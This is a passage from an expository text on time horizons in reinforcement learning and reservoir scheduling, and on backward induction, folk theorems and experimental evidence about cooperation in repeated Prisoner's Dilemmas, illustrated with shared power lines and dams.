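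Short episodes can therefore train an agent for a long task, but only if its value estimates are reliable where the episode stops. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states so that the agent sees enough of the task. For a reservoir that takes years to refill, some training episodes would have to start with the reservoir nearly empty. Otherwise the agent would have no experience for estimating how much reward to expect once the reservoir is empty.

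### Agents that cannot see the clock

When a task really ends at a deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the time remaining in the agent's observation. In their smallest example, which has two states, the agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, but an agent that doesn't observe the time remaining cannot identify the last step, so the best it can do is never jump.

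An agent that isn't told how much time is left can also learn misleading value estimates. In one small grid, reaching one goal earned 50 and reaching another earned 20, each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that was told the remaining time headed for the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stood still. An agent that wasn't told always set off, even when it could not arrive, because it had learned a single average value for each square from visits with different amounts of time left. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit, and so learned as if the task had no limit, went for the more valuable goal.

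The patch shows how such averages can become unstable. Let an agent without a clock train in 80-step episodes with γ = 0.99, and let its algorithm treat the time limit as a termination. While the agent shows restraint, one in 80 of its steps on a healthy patch ends the episode, so it learns a value v that satisfies

v = 1 + 0.99 × (79/80) × v

which gives about 45. That is less than 50, so the agent switches to stripping, even though restraint over the whole 80 steps has a discounted value of about 55. Once it strips on the first step, it no longer reaches the time limit with a healthy patch. One step of restraint followed by stripping then appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, and restraint looks better again. Pardo and colleagues identify the general cause: the chance of an ending that such an agent perceives depends on its own current behaviour.

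Giving agents a clock substantially improved their performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks. The difference was clearest at γ = 1, where training without a clock often diverged. In 300-step episodes, the hopping robot with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This was the right behaviour for the task as set, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

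A visible deadline can also encourage risk. In another test, a car in a queue had to reach an exit nine places ahead. At each step, staying in the queue gave it a 50% chance of advancing, while overtaking gave it an 80% chance of advancing and a 10% chance of crashing. The agent with a clock learned to overtake more or less often depending on the time left and the distance to the exit.

Agents that aren't given the time often still do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including episodes so long that the agent rarely reaches the time limit, a low discount factor γ, and observations that happen to reveal the time. In a harvest game, a thinning orchard could indicate the time.

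### Planning windows and the value of stored water

Engineers who schedule reservoirs and batteries also plan over finite windows, because forecasts of prices and inflows soon become unreliable. A common method is rolling-horizon control, in which the planner works out the best schedule for a window of, say, 48 hours, carries out only the first step, then moves the window forward and plans again.

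Replanning at every step over a moving window can by itself prevent some end effects. If an owner can strip the patch in one step, every plan for a window of two or more steps leaves the stripping until the end of the window, which the planner never reaches because the window keeps moving. But if stripping takes ten steps, the best plan within a window of ten steps or fewer is to begin at once. To prevent this, the window has to be longer than the time needed to drain the stock.

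Even a window that meets this condition can be too short for a reservoir that stores autumn rain for the winter. A 48-hour plan contains no winter prices, so the planner sells the water at the best price it can find in the next two days. Planners therefore add a terminal value, V, and maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(stock left after step n)

The owner will not strip the patch on the last step if a healthy patch is valued at 49 or more at the end of the window. If that end value, V, equals the true future value of the stock, even a one-step window leads to the right decision. Bootstrapping at a time limit makes the same correction with a learned estimate of V. A cruder alternative is to require the storage to finish at its starting level, which prevents the plan from emptying a battery but also stops the operator from running it down on an unusually profitable day.

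In hydropower, planners usually express V through the water value, which is the expected future income from one more unit of stored water. The operator releases water when the current price exceeds this value. Suppose next season is equally likely to be dry or wet, and power will sell for 80 dollars a megawatt-hour if it is dry and 30 if it is wet. In a half-full reservoir, one more megawatt-hour of water is worth 55 dollars. In a full one, the extra water would spill in a wet season and earn nothing, so it is worth only half of 80, or 40 dollars. At today's price of 50, the operator should hold water in the half-full reservoir and release it from the full one. A scheduler with no terminal value would release it from both.

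Planners calculate water values by working backwards from a distant date, typically week by week and over many possible sequences of inflow. A short-term model then uses the results to value the water left in the reservoir at the end of its window. The long calculation also requires an assumption about the value of water at its own end date, but that assumption has little effect on today's decision if the reservoir will fill and empty several times before then.

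### Episode lengths in energy benchmarks

Benchmarks for energy control often have much longer episodes than harvest games. CityLearn simulates groups of buildings with batteries and other storage, and the data for its 2022 competition cover a year in hourly steps. Grid2Op, developed by the French transmission operator RTE, simulates a power network. Scenarios for its 14-substation practice grid run for up to 28 days in five-minute steps.

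| Environment | Full episode | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons harvest game | 1,000 steps | 100 steps | time limit |
| CityLearn, 2022 data | 8,760 steps (one year) | 4.2 days | end of the data |
| Grid2Op, 14 substations | 8,064 steps (28 days) | 8.3 hours | blackout or end of the data |

For a controller meant to run indefinitely, a blackout is a true termination, but the end of the data is only a time limit. Grid2Op's basic interface returns the same "done" signal for both, so the designer has to separate them. Otherwise the algorithm will assign a future value of zero to a grid that survived all 28 days, as it does to one that has just collapsed.

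In CityLearn, an agent that sees the date could drain its batteries in the final hours of the year without penalty, unless the designer scores the remaining charge. If a battery cycles once a day, this gains at most about one extra discharge in 365, which hardly changes the annual score. A one-year episode is also long enough to show the consequences of charging a battery badly. For an aquifer that responds over decades, the same episode would end before most of the consequences appeared.

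### Backward induction in a finite game

A correct terminal value solves the end-of-horizon problem for a single owner, but it does not solve the dilemma between owners. For example, the water value at an upstream dam normally includes that owner's future income but not downstream owners' income from the same water.

Suppose two operators play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0 for exactly ten rounds, and both know the number. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round. Defection earns 4 instead of 3 if the other operator cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so both defect. In round nine, each knows that both will defect in round ten whatever happens now. Neither choice can be rewarded or punished later, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round one. Each operator ends with 10 units,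 although each would have had 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

This reasoning, called backward induction, gives the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Subgame perfection requires this to hold from every point in the game onwards, including points the players would never reach by following their strategies. The stricter requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

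Backward induction also changes when owners strip a shared patch. For example, two owners might each earn 1 unit a step while both show restraint. An owner who strips the patch alone takes all 50 units, and if both strip at once, each gets 25. On the last step, both will strip. One step earlier, if the other owner waits, waiting brings 1 unit now and 25 on the next step, while stripping brings 50. If the other owner strips, stripping too brings 25 instead of nothing. The same comparison holds at every earlier step, so both strip at the start, whereas a lone owner would wait until the end.

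### A second equilibrium makes a final threat credible

Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that backward induction forces the one-shot equilibrium in a finite game if that equilibrium is unique. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition.

To see why, we can give both operators a third option, disconnecting from a line they share. If both disconnect, each gets −1. If only one does, the sudden imbalance damages both systems and each gets −2. Mutual disconnection is now an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because an operator that stayed connected alone would get −2 instead of −1. Mutual defection, which gives each operator 1, is still an equilibrium.

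In a game of two rounds, the operators can now cooperate in the first. Each plans to defect in round two if both cooperated, and to disconnect otherwise. An operator that defects in round one gets 4 units instead of 3, but then gets −1 instead of 1 in round two, for a net loss of 1. The threat to disconnect is credible because neither operator wants to stay connected if the other is disconnecting. Over ten rounds, the same approach supports nine rounds of cooperation and one of defection, for an average of 2.8 units per round. As the game gets longer, the average approaches 3.

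Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general version. Under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs are as close as desired to any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, extended this line of work to games with discounting.

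After a breach, both operators would do better to forgive it and take 1 unit each than to disconnect and lose 1 each. If they can talk before the final round, they might agree to forgive the breach, and knowing this beforehand would weaken the threat to disconnect.

### Doubt about the other player

Backward induction also requires each player to be sure of how the other will reason. David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that a small doubt about this can support cooperation until near the end.

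Suppose one operator thinks there is a small chance that its neighbour always returns cooperation for cooperation, perhaps because the neighbour's controller follows a fixed rule. A neighbour with no such rule has a reason to act as if it had one, because defecting early would reveal that it doesn't and lead to mutual defection for the rest of the game. The first operator can then expect either type to cooperate for now, so it has a reason to cooperate too. As the end approaches, the neighbour has fewer rounds left in which to benefit from its reputation, and eventually a single gain from defecting is worth more than keeping that reputation.

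Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a simpler calculation to measure how much trust cooperation needs. They compare a player who always defects with one who cooperates until someone defects, and ask how likely the other player must be to follow the second strategy for the two to earn the same. For a game of H rounds, the answer is

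p = ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g)

where g = (T − R)/(R − P) is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P) is the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured against the benefit of mutual cooperation.

For the payoffs above, g and ℓ are both one half, so p = 0.5/(H − 1). A player must believe its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate in a two-round game, 5.6% in a ten-round game and 0.05% in a game of 1,000 rounds. A longer game multiplies the benefit of mutual cooperation, while trusting the wrong partner still leads to only one bad round. The calculation leaves out the option of cooperating at first and defecting near the end, which does better than either strategy against a conditional cooperator.

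Roy Radner showed in 1986 that players can also cooperate in a finite game if they do not optimise exactly. In 1,000 rounds of this dilemma, defecting only in the last round raises a player's total from 3,000 to 3,001. A player satisfied with a total within 1 unit of the maximum has no reason to defect in that round, so the first step of the backward induction fails.

### Random endings

If nobody knows which round will be the last, backward induction has no starting point. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability q. The first round certainly takes place, the second does so with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected total payoff is

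u₁ + qu₂ + q²u₃ + …

which is a discounted sum with q as the discount factor. A player who also discounts each round by a factor d has a strategic discount factor of δ = dq.

If the chance of continuing after each round is a constant q, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − q), so q = 0.999 gives the same expected length as a harvest episode of 1,000 steps. In a fixed episode, 100 steps remain after step 900. With the random ending, players who reach step 900 still expect about 1,000 more, so they have as much reason to protect the relationship as they did at the start. If the chance of continuing falls as a known date approaches, they have less reason to protect it, as in a fixed episode.

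An agent that cannot observe the step number may experience a fixed ending as almost random. If it stays in similar states throughout a 1,000-step episode, it encounters the ending on about one step in 1,000. Backward induction starts from a known final step, but most harvest agents observe only the part of the map around them, not the step number. A failure to cooperate in these games is therefore weak evidence of backward induction. That explanation would be more plausible if the designer gave the agents a step counter.

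### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested whether people respond to the possibility of future rounds or only to the length of a game. For the experiment, 390 undergraduates played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money on computers. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the game continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the die-roll games. No pair met in more than one game.

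Leaving out the first three games of each treatment, when most of the learning took place, the percentage of cooperative choices in the longest games was:

| Round | Random ending, continuation probability 3/4 | Fixed ending after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 10.6 |

Both groups could expect four rounds in total, but cooperation in round one was almost 12 percentage points higher when the ending was random. In the fixed-length game, cooperation had fallen by round four to about the 9% to 10% seen in one-round games. First-round cooperation also differed in games with an expected length of two rounds, at 30.9% when a die decided the ending and 13.3% when the length was fixed.

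Misunderstanding the die is unlikely to explain the difference. In a separate experiment, Dal Bó asked people to estimate how long such games would last, and 92.7% gave the correct length or a lower one.

Cooperation also depended on the payoffs. The two payoff tables differed only in what players earned for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which were each worth 10 points more in one table. At a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only under the table with the higher payoffs. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds under that table and 3.2% under the other.

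Still, fewer than half of the players cooperated in the first round even at a continuation probability of 3/4, where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under both tables. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave subjects more practice, with 23 to 77 repeated games each. Cooperation fell to low levels with experience where it could not be an equilibrium, and experienced players often failed to achieve it even where it could. Dal Bó and Fréchette question the common assumption that people cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

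### How quickly finite games unravel

Backward induction predicts that players will defect from round one, but people don't do this at first. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether they learn to. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five of those experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult version.

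The table shows the trust each game needed, calculated from the formula above, and the results for the first 15 games and the later ones.

| Game | Trust needed (p) | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1%, then 19.5% | 4.1%, then 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3%, then 57.1% | 7.9%, then 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0%, then 45.2% | 10.4%, then 3.8% |
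| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7%, then 88.2% | 9.0%, then 3.0% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in the two middle games, one with four rounds and one with eight, would take the same trust in the other player. Initial cooperation rates in the two games were not statistically different. If people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round game should have had the higher rate. A longer horizon seems to have encouraged cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

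First-round cooperation rose in the eight-round games, but play near the end moved in the direction backward induction predicts. Players learned to cooperate up to some planned round and then defect for good. In the easy eight-round game, behaviour consistent with such a plan rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round six is to defect from round five, so players defect earlier as they gain experience. Among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

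In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected. Players' beliefs about the other player's next action were generally accurate, and they expected play to unfold differently in games with a fixed ending than in games with an indefinite one.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games to see where unravelling would lead. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, though it was still slowly declining. In the other three versions, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%. They then gave the difficult payoffs to the simulated players from the easy eight-round game, without changing how those players learned. Cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs explained most of the difference in speed.

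## When future punishment can sustain cooperation

If nobody knows which round will be the last, an operator that cheats can always expect a later round in which its neighbour responds. Whether that prospect deters cheating depends on how much the operator gains by cheating, how much it loses when punished and how much weight it gives to later rounds.

### Two operators on one line

Suppose two operators share a power line, and in each round each operator either keeps to its share or overdraws. If both keep to their shares, each gets 3. If one overdraws alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both overdraw, each gets 1. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far with T raised from 4 to 5, and overdrawing is still the better choice in any single round.

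Let both operators follow a trigger strategy with permanent punishment, often called grim trigger: show restraint until the other overdraws, then overdraw in every later round. Restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Overdrawing brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Garrido-Merchán calculates that below the threshold, at δ = 0.4, overdrawing is worth more than restraint (about 5.67 versus 5), while above it, at δ = 0.6, restraint is worth more (7.5 versus 6.5). For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

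An operator with the δ of 0.933 per year calculated earlier would pass this test even if each round lasted ten years, meaning it could overdraw for a decade before its neighbour responded. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent cooperation between infrastructure operators with these payoffs.

A temporary punishment can also sustain cooperation. If both operators overdraw for n rounds after a breach and then return to restraint, the offender gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next n rounds. The threat deters a breach if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ is at least 1.

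| Rounds of mutual overdrawing | Lowest δ that deters a breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.519 |
| Permanent | 0.5 |

Most of the deterrence comes from the first few rounds of punishment, so an operator with a discount factor δ well above one half loses little of it by promising to forgive afterward.

Under tit-for-tat, an operator starts with restraint and then copies whatever its neighbour did in the previous round. If the neighbour plays this way, an operator can overdraw once and show restraint in the next round while the neighbour overdraws, after which both return to restraint. The operator gains 2 now and gets 0 instead of 3 a round later, so it comes out ahead if 2 > 3δ. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains cooperation only if δ ≥ 2/3. Below that level, the operator gains by repeating this pattern. Garrido-Merchán calculates that at δ = 0.6, alternating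 between overdrawing and restraint is worth about 7.81, against 7.5 for constant restraint and 6.5 for constant overdrawing.

### Feasible payoffs and the minmax payoff

Folk theorems extend this reasoning to almost every outcome of almost every repeated game. The name dates from the 1950s, when many game theorists knew the basic result but nobody had published it.

The theorems are about average payoffs per round. For a player who discounts future rounds, the average is the discounted sum of payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ. Average payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by mixing outcomes, for example by taking turns or following a lottery whose result everyone can see. On the shared line, the feasible pairs fill the four-sided region with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

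Each operator's minmax payoff is 1. The worst one operator can do to the other is overdraw, and the other's best response is to overdraw too. No equilibrium can give an operator an average payoff below 1, because it could get at least that much by always overdrawing.

The basic folk theorem is the converse. Any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff are the average payoffs of some equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In the proof, everyone follows the agreed pattern until someone breaks it, after which the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever.

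### Making punishment credible

The basic theorem requires only that no player can gain by changing its own strategy at the start, so it allows empty threats that subgame perfection would rule out.

Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect on the shared line. After one breach, two operators following it would take turns overdrawing indefinitely. At any δ above 2/3, the injured operator would do better to skip the punishment and return to restraint.

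James Friedman's 1971 result avoids the problem with a milder threat. After a breach, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium, as *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the result. Permanent punishment on the shared line is a threat of this kind. The one-shot equilibrium there gives each operator a payoff of 1, which is also its minmax payoff, so Friedman's theorem covers all the payoffs that the basic theorem does.

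In other games, the one-shot equilibrium gives players more than their minmax payoffs, and punishments harsher than that equilibrium may hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which one player can hold the other to its minmax payoff of 0 only by accepting −2 itself. To make the punisher carry this out, players could threaten a longer punishment for failing to punish, then a still longer one for failing to carry out that punishment, and so on. The punishments can keep getting longer if there is no discounting, but with discounting, distant rounds count for so little that at some level the threat becomes too weak.

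Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is mutual punishment. After any breach, each player holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed pattern. If either breaks off the punishment, the count starts again. In their example, mutual punishment gives each player −1. Suppose the agreed pattern gives each player 0.5 a round and the punishment lasts one round. A player who refuses the punishment gets 0 instead of −1 now, but then gets −1 instead of 0.5 in the next round. Refusing brings no gain if 1.5δ ≥ 1, so a δ of 2/3 is enough to deter it without an endless chain of threats.

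With three or more players, there may be no single set of actions that punishes everyone at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin reward the punishers instead. The group holds the offender to its minmax payoff long enough to cancel its gain from defecting, then moves to a permanent arrangement that gives each punisher slightly more than it would otherwise have had. Their theorem therefore also requires full dimensionality, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level has as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to reward one player without rewarding another.

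They also show what can go wrong without the condition. In their three-player game, everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same of two actions, and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff of at least 1/4 for any δ below 1. The three payoffs are always equal, so any reward for a punisher also rewards the offender.

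### Players who care only about averages

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, proved folk theorems for players who do not discount future payoffs. If players judge a stream of payoffs by its long-run average, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff, however many players there are. Aumann and Shapley's work had circulated since 1976 before they published it in *Long-Term Competition* (1994).

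A finite punishment is enough to sustain cooperation when operators care only about their long-run average payoffs. No finite run of rounds changes that average, so an operator has no reason to commit a breach that will be followed by a finite punishment, and the punishers lose nothing on average, however large their losses in each round. For the same reason, two operators could overdraw for a thousand years before starting to show restraint without lowering their averages.

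*Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) replaces the long-run average for this reason. Under the overtaking criterion, a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by some minimum amount. Finite gains and losses now matter, but a loss next century matters as much as one today. On the shared line, one round of mutual overdrawing would exactly cancel the 2-unit gain from a breach, and a second round would turn the breach into a loss.

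Rubinstein proved that any outcome that gives every player strictly more than its minmax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. His strategies punish an offender just long enough to remove the profit from the offense, and they also punish anyone who fails to take part in the punishment.

| Result | How players value the future | Payoffs it covers | Credible after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
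| Basic folk theorem | discounting, δ near 1 | above minmax | not always |
| Friedman, 1971 | discounting, δ near 1 | above a one-shot equilibrium | yes |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, two players | discounting, δ near 1 | above minmax | yes |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, three or more | discounting, δ near 1 | above minmax, with full dimensionality | yes |
| Aumann and Shapley; Rubinstein | long-run average | at or above minmax | yes |
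| Rubinstein | overtaking | above minmax | yes |

All of these results assume that players see every past action. Slow or noisy meters weaken the threats.

### Larger groups

The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) does not depend directly on the number of operators, so a larger group changes it only by changing the payoffs. This can raise or lower the threshold, depending on how the damage spreads.

Suppose each operator that overdraws gains 6 and causes a total loss of 8, which all operators on the line share equally, including the offender. With two operators, a lone breach brings a net gain of 6 − 4 = 2, and mutual overdrawing leaves each operator 8 − 6 = 2 worse off than mutual restraint. The threshold is 1/2, as before. With ten operators, the offender's share of the loss is only 0.8, so a lone breach brings a net gain of 5.2, while mutual overdrawing still leaves each operator 2 worse off. The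 threshold rises to 5.2/7.2, or about 0.72.

Alternatively, suppose each breach lowers every operator's payoff by 4, however many operators there are. A lone breach still gives the operator who commits it a net gain of 2. But if ten operators all overdraw, each gains 6 but loses 40, so the punishment is much worse and the threshold falls to about 0.06.

| Operators | Fixed total loss, shared equally | Fixed loss for each operator |
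|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Very many | 0.75 | close to 0 |

A small efficiency loss on a feeder may resemble the case where operators share the loss, while a tripped line that cuts off every household is closer to the case where each operator bears the full loss.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone learns of a breach and responds to it. Both assumptions are harder to meet in larger groups. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models with large populations, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are available. Collective punishment also harms operators who did nothing wrong, such as the other nine when one of ten overdraws and the group responds by abandoning restraint.

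### Unequal patience and one-sided punishment

Fudenberg and Maskin give all players the same δ. If operators differ in patience, each operator's δ must be high enough to sustain cooperation. On the shared line, an operator with δ = 0.9 and a neighbour with δ = 0.4 cannot sustain mutual restraint at 3 each, because the neighbour would overdraw at once. A larger group is more likely to include an operator that is too impatient. If each operator has an independent 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81% for two operators but only 35% for ten.

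The patient operator may be able to pay its impatient neighbour enough to show restraint. An operator will show restraint if its average payoff from doing so is at least (1 − δ)T + δP, which for the impatient neighbour is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. A payment of 0.4 after each round in which it shows restraint would be enough. The patient operator would keep 2.6 a round, still far more than the 1 it would get from mutual overdrawing.

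The ability to punish can also be unequal. The owner of a dam at the top of a river can hold back water from the dams below, but the downstream owners can't do the same to it. If the river were their only connection, the upstream owner's minmax payoff would equal the most it could earn by running its dam solely for its own benefit, and it would not accept less however patient it was. The downstream owners need another way to respond, such as withholding payments or leaving a shared power pool. The mid-Columbia owners are connected in this way through their coordination agreements and the payments made under them.

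### Too many equilibria

Folk theorems show which outcomes patient players could sustain, but not whether players will cooperate or which equilibrium they will reach.

On the shared line, permanent mutual overdrawing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ, because overdrawing is each operator's best response if it expects the other to overdraw whatever happens. Patience adds other equilibria alongside this one.

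Very unequal outcomes are also possible. Suppose operator A overdraws in three of every five rounds while operator B shows restraint, and both show restraint in the other two. A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. B accepts this because mutual overdrawing would give it only 1. Permanent punishment can sustain the arrangement if δ is about 0.95 or higher. That requires more patience than an equal split, but a plausible amount for operators who deal with each other every month.

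Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from a report that two agents reached an equilibrium of this game, because this rules out only payoffs that are infeasible or below the minmax level. The useful question is which equilibrium they reached and why.

Doubt about whether the other player is rational can support cooperation in a long finite game, but Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the result depends on the kind of irrationality that players think possible. A theorist can obtain nearly the whole range of payoffs that the infinite game allows by choosing different kinds of irrational player, each with a tiny probability.

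### Would operators carry out the punishment?

Permanent punishment on the shared line is subgame perfect but wasteful. After a breach, both operators earn 1 a round when they could agree to start again and earn 3. Subgame perfection allows this waste because it only requires that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and in renegotiation both players change their strategies together.

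The possibility of a fresh start undermines the threat. If each operator expects the other to agree to one immediately, an operator who breaches gains an extra 2 and loses nothing later. The operators might then overdraw repeatedly, apologizing each time. The same difficulty weakened the threat to disconnect in the finite game, and it remains when the game has no end.

One remedy is a punishment that benefits the injured operator. After a breach, the offender shows restraint for one round while its neighbour overdraws, and then both return to restraint. The offender gets 0 in that round and the neighbour gets 5.

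- The breach brings 2 now and costs 3 a round later, so it doesn't pay if δ ≥ 2/3.
- An offender that refuses the penalty gets 1 instead of 0, but still faces the penalty in the next round, when it gets 0 instead of 3. Accepting is better if δ ≥ 1/3.
- The injured operator prefers the penalty round, worth 5, to an immediate fresh start, worth 3, so it has no reason to forgive the offender.

This arrangement needs the same patience as tit-for-tat, but its punishment ends after one round and is credible. It requires a record of who owes what, such as the mid-Columbia's hourly accounts of stored water, which would let operators settle a breach by repayment instead of abandoning the agreement.

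Renegotiation matters more when the parties can easily restore trust. Two utilities whose managers meet every month could probably agree within days to resume cooperating. Their cooperation would then depend less on threats of mutual harm than on penalties that compensate the injured side.

### What people do in repeated experiments

Since the theory allows so many outcomes, economists have used experiments to find out which ones occur. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combines data from many Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with random endings, where the continuation probability serves as δ. The 2016 manuscript covers 15 papers, 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but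 the main results also held in other researchers' data.

The continuation probability affects cooperation more as subjects gain experience. In the earliest experiments, in the 1970s and 1980s, subjects played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, and the continuation probability had a modest effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that increasing it from 0.105 to 0.895 would raise first-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in a subject's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

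The equilibrium threshold also mattered, but passing it was often not enough to sustain cooperation. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round. Cooperation is "risk dominant" if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to use permanent punishment or to always defect.

| | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
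|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34.3 | 51.2 | 35.6 | 54.2 |
| Seventh game | 13.9 | 48.8 | 16.1 | 55.9 |
| Fifteenth game | 16.7 | 53.1 | 20.3 | 63.1 |

The pooled data confirm the pattern in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Even where cooperation could be an equilibrium, only about half the subjects cooperated, and rates varied widely between treatments.

The equilibrium threshold's main omission is S, the payoff an operator gets when it shows restraint and its neighbour overdraws. In one treatment, the continuation probability was 0.75 and the ratio of the gain from defecting to the benefit of mutual cooperation was the same as on the shared line, so cooperation was an equilibrium by a wide margin. But the loss from being exploited was 16 times as large, as if the exploited operator on the shared line got −15 instead of 0, and by the seventh game almost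 nobody cooperated.

Risk dominance takes this loss into account. With g and ℓ defined as before, it requires

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

On the shared line, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/2, so the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the payoff of 0 were −15, ℓ would be 8 and the threshold would be 0.9.

A finer measure is how much trust in the other player is needed for cooperation. The formula given earlier for finite games, p = ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g), also works here if H is the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ).

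| δ | Trust needed if the exploited operator gets 0 | If it gets −15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 50% |
| 0.933 | 4% | 38% |

In the experiments, cooperation was high only where the trust needed was low. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. By the fifteenth game, differences in the trust needed had a clear effect only where cooperation was risk dominant. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold predicted behaviour about as well as the trust needed did, and the two measures were so closely correlated that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which was better.

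For operators, this suggests that reducing the damage from a single betrayal can do more for cooperation than lengthening an already long relationship. An owner that holds water back for its neighbours and then finds the reservoir empty is in a worse position than one that loses an hour's revenue. Students playing for small sums are only a rough guide to how utilities behave, though, and most of these experiments involved pairs. Dal Bó and Fréchette also cite a study by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which groups contributed no more to a public good when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed.

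Luck in earlier games also affected behaviour. Subjects whose previous partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. They were about six points more likely to do so if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. When cooperation requires about as much trust as people initially have in each other, a few early encounters could therefore lead similar groups to very different outcomes.

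People's strategies broadly fit the theory's account of why cooperation lasts. Permanent defection, permanent punishment and tit-for-tat together accounted for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated or elicited strategies. Unconditional cooperation was rare. People who cooperated mostly did so only if the other player did too, and many used tit-for-tat even though its threat is not subgame perfect.

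## When the shared resource can be run down for good

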